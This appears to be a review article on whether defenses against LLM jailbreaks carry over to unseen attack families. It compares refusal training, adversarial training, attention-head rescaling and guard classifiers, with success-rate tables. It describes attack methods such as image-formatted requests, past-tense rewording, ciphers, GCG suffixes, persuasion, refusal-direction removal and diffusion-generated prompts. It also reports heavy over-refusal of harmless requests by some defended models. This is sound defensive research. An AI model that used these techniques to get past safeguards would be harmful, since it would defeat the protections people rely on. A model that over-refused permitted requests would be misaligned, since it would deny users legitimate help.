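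Form also affects whether models refuse harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the benign prompts that Broomfield and colleagues presented in unusual picture formats. Attacks using color-coded sets of pictures succeeded against it only 1% of the time, but some of that apparent safety may come from refusing the format regardless of content.

Their proposed defense, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, changes the form back. A model first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction, without answering it. If the protected model refuses the rewritten version, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise the model answers the original input. They tested this with GPT-4o in both roles, on the two kinds of picture attack that had worked best against it:

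| System | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With NeMo Guardrails, an existing defense | 7% | 42% |
| With the Structure Rewriting Guardrail | 6% | 17% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that form causes the failures, because the guardrail adds no new training about harm. GPT-4o could already refuse most of these requests once they were in plain English. The guardrail is less convincing as a finished defense, because the test covers only one model and two attacks that the same team built. An attacker who knows about the rewriting step could also try to mislead it, and the rewriting model has to understand the input at least as well as the model it protects.

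Writing style may matter too. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) paired harmful requests in prose with verse versions that had the same intent. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) summarizes that work as showing that verse alone was enough to get prohibited responses. But a poem adds imagery and tone, so it matches the original's meaning less closely than a translation does.

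### Does reasoning about a written policy generalize further?

A model could do the rewriting itself by working out what a request means before deciding whether to answer. OpenAI trained its o-series models to do something like this, using a method called deliberative alignment. It started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, put the relevant safety policy in the prompt, and had the model produce reasoning and answers that referred to the policy. It then removed the policy text from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the results, so that the model learned to recall the policy without being shown it. After that, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model that could see the policy.

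OpenAI illustrates this with a request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code. The model o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, recognizes that the user wants help evading the police, checks the policy and refuses. The decision depends on the decoded text, so in principle the choice of code shouldn't matter.

One example doesn't establish that. A more informative experiment would leave encoded and non-English requests out of the safety training, then test the model on both. OpenAI's announcement says the method generalizes strongly to situations outside the training data, but gives no figures for this and doesn't say whether o1 had seen encoded requests during safety training.

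Outside tests of o1 were less encouraging. In the past-tense study, the attack success rate was 78% for o1-preview, not much lower than GPT-4o's 88%, although o1-preview's harmful answers tended to be less specific. A filter that OpenAI had put in front of the o1 models blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found o1 relatively safer overall but still vulnerable to requests encoded as mathematics. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are better evidence about the first version of the method than about its limits.

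Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless requests. One version learned direct refusals. The other learned to refuse the same harmful requests after step-by-step reasoning, using reasoning that GPT-4o had written according to a set of guidelines. Neither version trained on any of the jailbreaks below.

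| Test | Direct refusals, 8B | Direct refusals, 70B | Reasoning, 8B | Reasoning, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat (mostly role-play) | 45.5% | 70% | 4% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 94.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 40% | 17% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 72% | 44% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 94% | 68% | 58% |

Reasoning helped against every attack, but by very different amounts. It seems to cause little extra over-refusal. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training, the model's score for answering harmless requests that look harmful fell only from 95% to 92%. The benefit was also smaller on this model. The success rate fell from 21% to 6% for past-tense attacks and from 32% to 26% for persuasion attacks.

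The content of the reasoning also matters. When a weaker model wrote the reasoning used for training, past-tense attacks succeeded 64% of the time on the 8B model, more often than after training on direct refusals. On a smaller training set, basic step-by-step reasoning cut the success rate of Self Cipher attacks from 50% to 2.5%, but that of role-play attacks only from 31.5% to 30%. In one example, the model called the request harmful and then played the role anyway. Role-play success fell to 4.5% only after the training also taught the model to score the safety of its own reasoning and base its final answer on the scores.

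This comparison doesn't show that reasoning fixes mismatched generalization but not competing objectives, because it doesn't cleanly separate the two mechanisms. Despite its name, Self Cipher doesn't encode anything. It relies on a role and on examples in plain language.

Wang and colleagues noticed that most successful PAIR attacks invented a role or scenario, so they added a specific guideline about this to the prompt. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 14% against the smaller reasoning model and from 58% to 4% against the larger one. Because they wrote the guideline after studying the attack, PAIR was no longer a held-out family by then.

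Wang and colleagues also argue that models trained on direct refusals already know enough to resist these attacks. They sampled many answers per prompt and counted an attack as failed if at least one answer was safe. With 64 samples, persuasion succeeded on 32% of requests to the 8B model, down from 92%. This test is generous, because a model that refuses 5% of the time would produce at least one refusal in 64 independent tries about 96% of the time. The result shows that the model can still refuse under attack, but not that it reliably recognizes the harm.

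Later work suggests that training a model to reason about safety does not replace its old behavior. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on reasoning written by stronger ones. For many of the prompts where a trained model gave an unsafe answer, more than half of its other answers to the same prompt were safe. The unsafe answers also had activations closer to those of the model before this training. Choosing the answer least like the original model out of eight cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but also lowered scores on two tests of general ability by 8% and 11%.

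Reasoning can also lead a model to comply with harmful requests. Yong and Bach's *Self-Jailbreaking* (2026) found that after training on harmless mathematics or code, reasoning models would generate innocent explanations for harmful requests and then comply, much like o1 treating a historical question as harmless. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* suggests that safety reasoning learned only in English may not carry over when a model reasons in another language, though its author offers this as an interpretation, not a finding.

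### Similar meaning is not enough

These results are evidence that similar meaning is not enough for refusal training to carry over to a new form of a request. A picture of a sentence means the same as the sentence, but Gemini 1.5 Flash was 24 times as likely to give a harmful answer to the picture. The past-tense study is slightly weaker evidence, because changing the tense also changes the request's apparent purpose.

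Similarity of surface form explains these failures better. Requests that are put into pictures, encoded or split across messages look unlike the direct requests in a typical refusal dataset, so a defense that learned what direct requests look like should miss them. But word overlap alone is too simple a measure of surface form, because a past-tense question can get past the defense while sharing most of its words with the original request. For surface form to explain that failure, the model must have learned something more specific, such as that harmful requests are commands or begin with "how to".

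When Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmful training requests from 800 to 5,000, still all direct, the success rate of past-tense attacks against the models trained on direct refusals fell from 66% to 50% for the 8B model and from 69% to 40% for the 70B. The success rate of role-play attacks rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for the 8B and from 55% to 70% for the 70B. More examples of direct requests seem to have helped against past-tense attacks, which resemble them most. But Wang and colleagues also increased the harmless data from 2,500 to 30,000 requests, which may have made the models more willing to follow a role-play script.

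Languages are the awkward case for surface form. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier studies in which safety training in English also worked in other languages, even though a translation may share hardly a word with the original. They suggest that models represent the same concept similarly in different languages, but need distinct representations for different tenses. They didn't test this. If they're right, the similarity that matters is inside the model, and neither word counts nor a separate embedding model will measure it reliably. Wang and colleagues reason along the same lines, using an informal bound from the theory of how models adapt to new data:

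error on new attacks ≤ error on training requests + d + λ

Here d is the distance between the training requests and the new attacks in the model's own representations, and λ is an error the model can't avoid. More training on direct requests can reduce the first term without reducing d.

These results don't test the shared-mechanism hypothesis, because most of the rewordings exploit mismatched generalization, while the models had mainly learned to refuse plain requests, which don't exploit any weakness. A test would train a model to refuse requests in one unfamiliar form and then evaluate it on another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion nearly ran this test. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests and already had a set of future-tense requests, but they reported the fine-tuned models' results only for the present and past tense.

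## Does adversarial training on one attack protect against others?

Adversarial training tests this question more directly than training on plain requests does, because the model trains on one attack and researchers can then try attacks from other families. Protection usually carries over to attacks that work and read much like the training attack, but it carries over unevenly to other attacks. Some of the apparent carry-over comes from models that have also started refusing harmless requests.

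### The objective and its three versions

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and repairing it. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the standard objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in T(x) of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the model, θ its parameters, x a prompt, y the desired answer and L the loss. T(x) is the set of changes δ the attacker may make to x. The inner step finds the most damaging change, and the outer step trains the model to give the desired answer despite it.

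With language models, the attacker usually wants a particular harmful answer h. The inner step therefore finds the δ that makes h most likely, and the outer step minimizes

log p(h | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) − log p(ordinary answer | ordinary prompt)

The first term pushes the model away from the harmful answer, the second pulls it towards a refusal, and the third keeps it useful.

The three versions differ in T(x), and each rests on a different guess about what attacks have in common.

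The first version of adversarial training changes the prompt's text, for example by adding a suffix. It protects against other families of attacks only if they resemble the training attack, or if the training attack is strong enough to prepare the model for weaker ones. It is also slow, because generating attacks requires searching through combinations of tokens.

The second version changes the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token. The attacker may move each vector a small distance and can compute the direction directly from gradients. The guess is that a model that withstands all small changes to its embeddings should also withstand text attacks, since every text attack acts through them. But most of the altered vectors don't correspond to any real token, and replacing a one-line request with a 400-word role-play script is not a small change.

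The third version changes the activations in later layers. It assumes that attacks with very different text have similar effects deeper inside the model, so it is the closest of the three to the shared-mechanism hypothesis.

### R2D2: training on suffixes

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defenses, introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), the first adversarial training method to work well on chat models. R2D2 fine-tuned Mistral 7B using a pool of 180 harmful requests with GCG suffixes. In each of 500 rounds, it took eight requests from the pool, improved their suffixes against the current model, and trained the model to refuse the results. GCG then succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which is known for being hard to attack. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and the similar TAP.

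*MixAT* (2025) compares R2D2 with models trained in other ways. These are the attack success rates for versions of Zephyr-7B, with the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that each model answered in the last row:

| Test | Undefended | R2D2 (suffixes) | CAT (embeddings) | Persuasion only | MixAT (persuasion and embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85% | 0% | 5% | 55% | 12.5% |
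| Persuasion | 87.5% | 65% | 40% | 2.5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 15% | 0% |
| TAP | 85% | 15% | 42.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100% | 45% | 5% | 57.5% | 5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 33.6% | 50.8% | 94% | 74% |

Each attack had only 40 requests, so one request changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. R2D2 started from the base model rather than from Zephyr, so its carry-over figures are approximate.

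Training on suffixes protects poorly against persuasion, and vice versa. Carry-over is 0.26 (1 − 65/87.5) from suffixes to persuasion and 0.35 (1 − 55/85) from persuasion to suffixes. These results don't favor either hypothesis, because the two families differ in both wording and mechanism. Neither does the strong carry-over from persuasion to PAIR (0.85) and TAP (0.94), since all three produce fluent prompts that make a request look legitimate. Carry-over from persuasion to human-written jailbreaks is only 0.43, even though many of those are role-play prompts, which fit under competing objectives as persuasion does, so either wording matters or the competing-objectives category is too broad.

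R2D2's good results against PAIR and TAP look suspicious because the model refuses two thirds of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues traced this over-refusal partly to grammar. R2D2 often refused 40 harmless prompts they wrote in the style of HarmBench's harmful ones, such as a request for a story. In the *MixAT* comparison, it answered only 30% of them. R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse short commands. The same kind of shortcut could explain why ordinary refusal training misses harmful questions in the past tense.

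### What does the adversarial part add?

A drop in attack success after adversarial training may have little to do with the attacks. The model also sees many harmful requests paired with refusals, and those alone could help. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, included a control for this. They fine-tuned a model to refuse plain harmful requests without any attack, and compared it with adversarially trained versions. These are their attack success rates for Mistral-7B:

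| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Plain refusals | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |

Compared with the undefended model, R2D2 has a carry-over of 0.43 to PAIR and 0.74 to human-written jailbreaks. The plain-refusal control has 0.38 and 0.79, so training on suffixes added almost nothing against either family. It did help a lot against GCG itself and against AutoDAN, the other automatically optimized attack. Many studies omit the plain-refusal control, so their carry-over figures are probably too high.

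CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues' method, perturbs embeddings during training and used 299 times less compute than R2D2. It doesn't train on attacks written as text, so every family in the table is held out. It works very well against suffixes, which suggests that small changes to embeddings are a good stand-in for a short string of gibberish. The evidence on PAIR is mixed. Compared with plain refusals, CAT did slightly worse on Mistral-7B but roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. In the *MixAT* tests on Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded on 67.5% of requests before CAT and 70% after. PAIR rewrites the whole prompt, which may move it too far from the original request for small embedding changes to cover.

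Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack to the activations. Their attacker changes the activations at four layers to make a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway. They combined this with embedding attacks and tested Llama 3 8B:

| Training | PAIR | Answer opening written by the attacker | GCG | Many examples of compliance, plus GCG |
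|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Plain refusals | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Embeddings and activations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

All four attacks were held out of training, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. This is one of the better results for protection carrying over to other attacks. But the judge was unreliable. After reading responses, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that most of the "successes" of some attacks might be false positives.

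Training the model to give plain refusals protected it much better against GCG in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments than in Yu and colleagues', where GCG's success rate on the same model barely changed (27.1% before, 28.3% after). One difference is that Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model away from specific harmful answers, which Yu and colleagues did not. This could matter a lot, but neither team tested its effect.

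ReFAT, Yu and colleagues' own method, makes the strongest assumption about what attacks share. They take a model's average activations on harmful requests and subtract its average on harmless ones. The difference r is the "refusal feature", and they argue that jailbreaks work by suppressing it. During training, they often remove it from the activations h on harmful requests:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h)

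where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The model then has to learn to refuse without its most obvious sign of harm. No attack text is involved, yet ReFAT beat plain refusals on all four attacks on Mistral-7B while answering the same share of harmless requests. The gain over plain refusals is decent evidence that the four attacks share something.

This result is weaker evidence about what the attacks share. Yu and colleagues also restored the refusal feature in attack prompts that had succeeded, and all four attacks mostly stopped working, but any edit that close to the decision to refuse would probably stop them. Some GCG attacks still beat ReFAT by steering the model into Italian or slang, which differs from the standard English text used to define the feature. Yu and colleagues trained on 150 examples from XSTest, the source of their over-refusal test, so the over-refusal scores in the last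 column of their table may look better than they should.

Adversarial training on a model's activations can create a new weakness. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that this training concentrated refusal in a few directions, with two components accounting for about 75% of the variation. This made the model more vulnerable than other fine-tuned versions to an attack that removes the refusal direction computed from the model itself. The attack requires access to the model's weights, so someone who can only write prompts can't use it.

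### Wider coverage

If each kind of training covers different attacks, combining them should cover more. The *MixAT* method rewrites a harmful request as a persuasive prompt and then perturbs that prompt's embeddings. On Zephyr-7B, this training lowered the attack success rate to 0% for PAIR and TAP, both held out, and to 12.5% for GCG. On Llama 3 8B, GCG still succeeded 22.5% of the time, and the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 98% to 40%. Making GCG suffixes 10% of the training mix lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5%, but GCG was then no longer held out.

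Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found a family of attacks that gets past all of these defenses. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given the start of a harmful answer, the model writes prompts that might have come before it. These prompts succeeded against Llama 3 8B on 88% of requests after CAT, 94% after latent adversarial training and 77% after a MixAT version that included GCG. On Qwen2.5 14B, the figures for CAT and MixAT were 92% and 75%. The same models were almost immune to some other attacks, so a defender who tested only on GCG would have badly overestimated their robustness.

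Hu and colleagues blame the training prompts. Adversarial training makes a model robust in a small region around each prompt in its dataset, but the dataset covers little of what people could write. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT to prompts from the diffusion model. They prove that

|R − R′| ≤ 2Mε

where R is the average worst-case loss over real prompts, R′ is the same average over the diffusion model's prompts, M is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones. The bound is only useful if ε is small, and the proof assumes a limit on ε rather than establishing one.

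DAT reduced the success rate of the diffusion attack to 32% on Llama 3 8B and 14% on Qwen2.5 14B, but it had trained on that family of attacks. A version that trained on the diffusion prompts without perturbing embeddings is a clearer test of whether protection transfers. It held the diffusion attack to 23%, but Best-of-N, which tries many random alterations of a prompt, still succeeded 88% of the time. Against CAT, Best-of-N succeeded 0% of the time and the diffusion attack 88%. DAT was strong against both attacks, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 66% to 46% on Llama 3 8B and from 75% to 46% on Qwen2.5 14B.

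The coverage argument is close to the similarity hypothesis, and one of Hu and colleagues' experiments supports it. Increasing the number of training prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The prompts also had to be effective. At similar levels of helpfulness, training on the 16 least effective prompts per request left the attack succeeding 61% of the time, so they protected the model less than a single effective prompt did. All of the prompts came from the same diffusion model, which hints that a training prompt has to exploit a weakness as well as resemble an attack, though the ineffective prompts may just have been less coherent. Hu and colleagues motivate the method with past-tense and translated requests, but their five test attacks include neither.

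### Does carry-over improve with model size?

A larger model isn't reliably harder to jailbreak. *HarmBench* found no correlation between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reached the same conclusion for seven models of 3 to 14 billion. Size could still affect how well adversarial training on one attack protects against others.

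Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classifiers rather than chat models. They trained open Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to recognize spam, then trained them further on emails with GCG suffixes. This also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that adds a suffix too. When the attacker put the GCG string 90% of the way through the email instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving as training continued. When the string went at the beginning, training on suffixes didn't reliably protect models of any size.

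This result is hard for either hypothesis to explain in its simple form. Only the string's position changes across the three tests. The same algorithm produces it, it looks like gibberish each time, and it presumably exploits the same brittleness. The models must have learned something as specific as "ignore odd text near the end", with larger models learning a somewhat looser version. Howe and colleagues ran the beginning-of-email test only once per model. Spam filtering is also quite different from refusing harmful requests, so the result may not transfer to chat models.

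The length of an adversarial suffix matters less than its position. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that a model can learn to resist suffixes of length M by training on suffixes with length on the order of √M.

For chat models, one comparison within a family in the *MixAT* results points the other way. After the models were trained on persuasion alone, PAIR succeeded on 50% of requests to Qwen2.5 14B and 92.5% to Qwen2.5 32B. Persuasion also still succeeded 35% of the time on the larger model, compared with 10% on the smaller one, so weak training looks like a better explanation than a failure to generalize. Adding embedding attacks to the training lowered PAIR's success rates to 7.5% and 2.5%, respectively.

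### AttentionSwitch

The most direct recent test of carry-over between families comes from a defense that leaves the model's weights alone. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, adjust its attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Their method picks 20% of the heads and multiplies each one's output by

α = exp[ log 5 × tanh( q · w/√d + b ) ]

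where q is the head's query vector (which determines what it looks for at that token), d is the length of that vector, and w and b are learned. The factor α can range from 0.2 to 5, so it can turn a head down or up, and it depends on the prompt. The method rescales heads only while the model reads the prompt, not while it writes the answer.

Training selects the heads and learns the factors together, using refusals as targets for harmful prompts and the undefended model's own answers as targets for harmless ones. The attacks are fixed examples, and no inner step searches for stronger ones, so this isn't adversarial training in the strict sense. But researchers can choose exactly which attack family the defense is trained on.

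In the main experiment, training used 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones: five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five with GCG suffixes. Obidov and colleagues then tested five open-weight models on 235 new prompts for each of nine attack types, six of which were unseen. They counted the "plain harmful" requests as one of the nine, although these aren't jailbreaks. Their judge agreed with a human annotator on 97% of 540 responses. The results below are averages over the five models:

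| Defense | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| AttentionSwitch | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.1% | 24.6% | 81.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights | 95.6% | 67.6% | 32.7% |
| DDPO, which adds a learned vector at one layer | 96.0% | 91.2% | 12.2% |
| ASGuard, which rescales selected heads by fixed amounts | 79.5% | 97.8% | 11.7% |

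Without a defense, the models rejected between 43.2% (OpenChat-3.5) and 87.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) of attacks, so several had little room to improve. After full fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 rejected 98.68% of attacks but answered only 4.40% of harmless prompts. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53% to 24%, which is about what random guessing would get. The high rejection rate therefore came from damage to the model rather than from learning to recognize attacks.

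Testing on six unseen attacks is also less impressive than it sounds, because five of them (PEZ, UAT, AutoPrompt, GBDA and GCG-M) optimize strings of tokens, as GCG does. GCG-M is itself a version of GCG. Only PAIR works very differently from the suffixes in the training data.

The single-family ablation is more informative. Obidov and colleagues repeated the training with all 15 harmful examples from one source. The rejection rates for groups of attacks below are averages of their separate results for each model and attack:

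| Harmful training examples | Human-written | GCG and the five similar attacks | PAIR | All nine | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 57.2% | 74.1% | 48.9% | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 94.4% | 96.7% | 93.8% | 96.44% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written only | 98.9% | 97.9% | 98.5% | 98.32% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG suffixes only | 93.7% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 97.18% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
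| All three | 88.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 96.58% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Measured by attack success, transfer from suffix attacks is 0.85 to both human-written jailbreaks and PAIR, far above the 0.26 from suffix attacks to persuasion in the *MixAT* comparison.

### A shared mechanism, or a model readier to refuse?

The ablation could mean that the attack families share a mechanism. If every attack weakens the same few heads, training on one attack would strengthen those heads and protect against the others. The ablation could also mean that the defense makes the model more likely to refuse regardless of the attack.

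The row for plain requests favors the second reading. Those 15 examples contain no jailbreaks, so the defense can't have learned from them how any attack works, yet it did nearly as well as the others. The shared-mechanism reading can explain this only if plain requests use the same refusal process that the attacks suppress. In that case, strengthening the process is almost the same as making the model more likely to refuse.

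The last row is also hard to explain if protection depends on exposure to an attack family. Models whose training included five human-written jailbreaks rejected 88.7% of new ones, compared with 94.4% for models trained only on plain requests and 93.7% for models trained only on suffixes. DeepSeek and OpenChat accounted for most of the shortfall.

The readiness to refuse must be selective, though, because with plain requests only, the models still answered 98.5% of harmless prompts, and over-refusal rose by less than two points. Fixed scaling factors, which don't depend on the prompt, also did worse than AttentionSwitch's, rejecting 82.9% of attacks at a similar level of over-refusal. The change seems to be in how the models respond to harm they can still recognize. Most of the nine attacks leave the request in readable English, with a suffix or a story around it, so a stronger response to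 the request itself would help against nearly all of them.

The attack family used in training still makes some difference. Training on human-written jailbreaks worked best against PAIR, with 98.5% of its prompts rejected, compared with 92.3% after training on suffixes. On DeepSeek, the rates were 98.3% and 83.4%. PAIR's prompts are closer to human-written jailbreaks than to suffixes in both style and mechanism, so we can't tell from these results which kind of similarity matters.

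Training on plain requests protected surprisingly well against suffixes here, given how little it helped in Yu and colleagues' control. This may be partly because the main test used suffixes that weren't tuned against the defended model. When Obidov and colleagues tuned them against a version trained on plain requests, carry-over fell from 0.85 to 0.64 for GCG and from 0.88 to 0.64 for PAIR. But 0.64 is still far better than the 0.09 that plain refusals achieved against GCG on Mistral-7B, so where in the model the training acts probably matters too.

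Three further tests would help separate the readings. The first would compare the heads that training selects for each attack family. Obidov and colleagues report that 71–79% of the selected heads were the same when they repeated the training with different random seeds, compared with 20% by chance, but every run used the same mix of attacks. The second would put harmless requests inside the suffixes and role-play scripts, since both of their over-refusal tests use plain prompts. The third would try ciphers and rare languages, which none of the nine attacks use. If the defense only strengthens the response to harm that a model already detects, it should do much worse on these attacks.

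## Do text classifiers trained on known jailbreaks catch new ones?

Text classifiers catch most new jailbreaks that read like their training examples and miss many that don't. This fits the similarity hypothesis, but in most of the tests the missed attacks also use a different mechanism from the familiar ones.

### What a guard can learn from prompts

A guard classifier reads a prompt x before the protected model answers it, and outputs p(x), its estimate of the probability that x is an attack. Developers train the guard on prompts labeled y = 1 for jailbreaks and y = 0 for harmless ones, adjusting it to reduce

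loss = −Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ]

They then pick a threshold t, and the system blocks every prompt with p(x) ≥ t. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts.

As in refusal training, a classifier can lower its training loss by learning shortcuts, such as a prompt's length, a phrase that many of the jailbreaks share, or the formatting of the forum they came from.

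*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared guards that rely on very different cues. The simplest uses regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a pattern for each training attack and had up to five tries to make it match the attack but none of a set of harmless prompts. The guard blocks a prompt if any pattern matches, so it responds only to surface form.

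Another guard is a linear classifier on text embeddings. A small, fixed embedding model turns the prompt into a vector e(x), and training finds weights w and a constant b for

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e(x) + b)))

Prompts with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same score, so this guard generalizes by semantic similarity almost by construction.

The most flexible of these guards is a fine-tuned language model. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to recognize unsafe requests. Fine-tuning changes how the model processes the whole prompt, so it could learn to recognize a phrase, a topic or the trick behind an attack.

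### Altered versions of known attacks

Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench to simulate a developer who notices a new attack and has to block it quickly. The guard trains on a few successful examples from each of six strategies. The test then uses new prompts from the same strategies, along with an altered variant of each:

| Strategy | Version in training | Altered variant |
|---|---|---|
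| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until the target complies | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or a script to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
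| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually towards the request | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |

A handful of examples is little to train on, so Peng and colleagues generated more with a technique they call jailbreak proliferation. A language model summarizes the strategy behind an observed jailbreak, then writes a similar prompt for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some of the generated prompts lost the original strategy, but the technique still helped a great deal.

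With one observed example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut attack success by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over three protected models. Most of the protection carried over, but the variants kept 6.4% of their earlier success rate, sixteen times the 0.4% that the original attacks kept. The patterns cut success on the original attacks by more than 93%, but they and the embedding classifier lost more of their protection on the variants than the fine-tuned guard did.

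The fine-tuned guard also gained most from proliferation. Its average attack success rate across original and altered attacks fell from 12% with no copies to about 1.3% with the full number of copies. The rates for patterns and embeddings roughly halved. Like the diffusion-prompt experiments in adversarial training, this suggests that a dense sample of prompts around a known attack helps. But the copies vary the wording while mostly keeping the strategy. Training on such examples is also how one would teach a model to recognize a mechanism, so the gain is compatible with both hypotheses.

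The cipher test comes closest to separating semantic similarity from shared mechanism, because Morse code exploits the same weakness as ASCII codes but looks different. But a guard could also pass this test by flagging anything that isn't ordinary language. Peng and colleagues wouldn't have detected this, because they measured false positives on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, few of which are likely to contain harmless messages in Morse code.

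Several of the other variants add a second mechanism. The altered Skeleton Key adds a dictated opening, and the altered Crescendo adds an encoding. A guard could block the encoded Crescendo prompts because it had learned the conversational pattern, or because it had learned from the cipher examples to flag encoded text. The many-shot prompts contain a cue that is even easier to learn. Llama Guard 2 blocked them all until Peng and colleagues inserted a note labeling each message safe, and a guard that learned to detect the note would catch both the original and the variant.

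The guards also trained on all six strategies at once, so they had already seen examples from every family. The benchmark is good evidence that developers can quickly block a known attack and its close relatives, but it doesn't test whether doing so protects against an unrelated attack.

### Leaving out a whole family

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, did hold out whole types. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, on about 1,500 jailbreaks from public collections plus harmless prompts. They removed one type of jailbreak from training at a time and tested on it:

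| Held-out type | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Acting as a superior model | 0% |
| Claiming administrator ("sudo") access | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 4% |
| Character role-play | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | 8% |

BERT missed 1.7% of new examples when all types were in the training data, so leaving a type out made little difference. However, the prompts are all human-written English, and most override refusal with competing instructions. The first three types in the table are also closely related, so when Hawkins and colleagues removed one of them, the other two stayed in the training data.

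Ethical appeals argue that the model has a moral reason to answer. They are the most distinct type in meaning, and BERT missed more of them than of any other type. Since they plausibly exploit competing objectives too, this is weak evidence that similarity matters even when the mechanism stays the same. Humans labeled only ten prompts as ethical appeals. A classifier with a little over 80% accuracy labeled the prompts that humans hadn't, so some prompts of the held-out type may have stayed in training under another label. Hawkins and colleagues also excluded non-English prompts and random-looking strings, which would have been much harder tests.

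Other studies hold out datasets instead of families. For *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) at IBM trained four classifiers on one group of datasets and tested them on both new prompts from those datasets and prompts from others:

| Classifier | Attacks caught, familiar datasets | Attacks caught, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on individual words | 61.8% | 39.6% |
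| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT | 96.3% | 91.0% |

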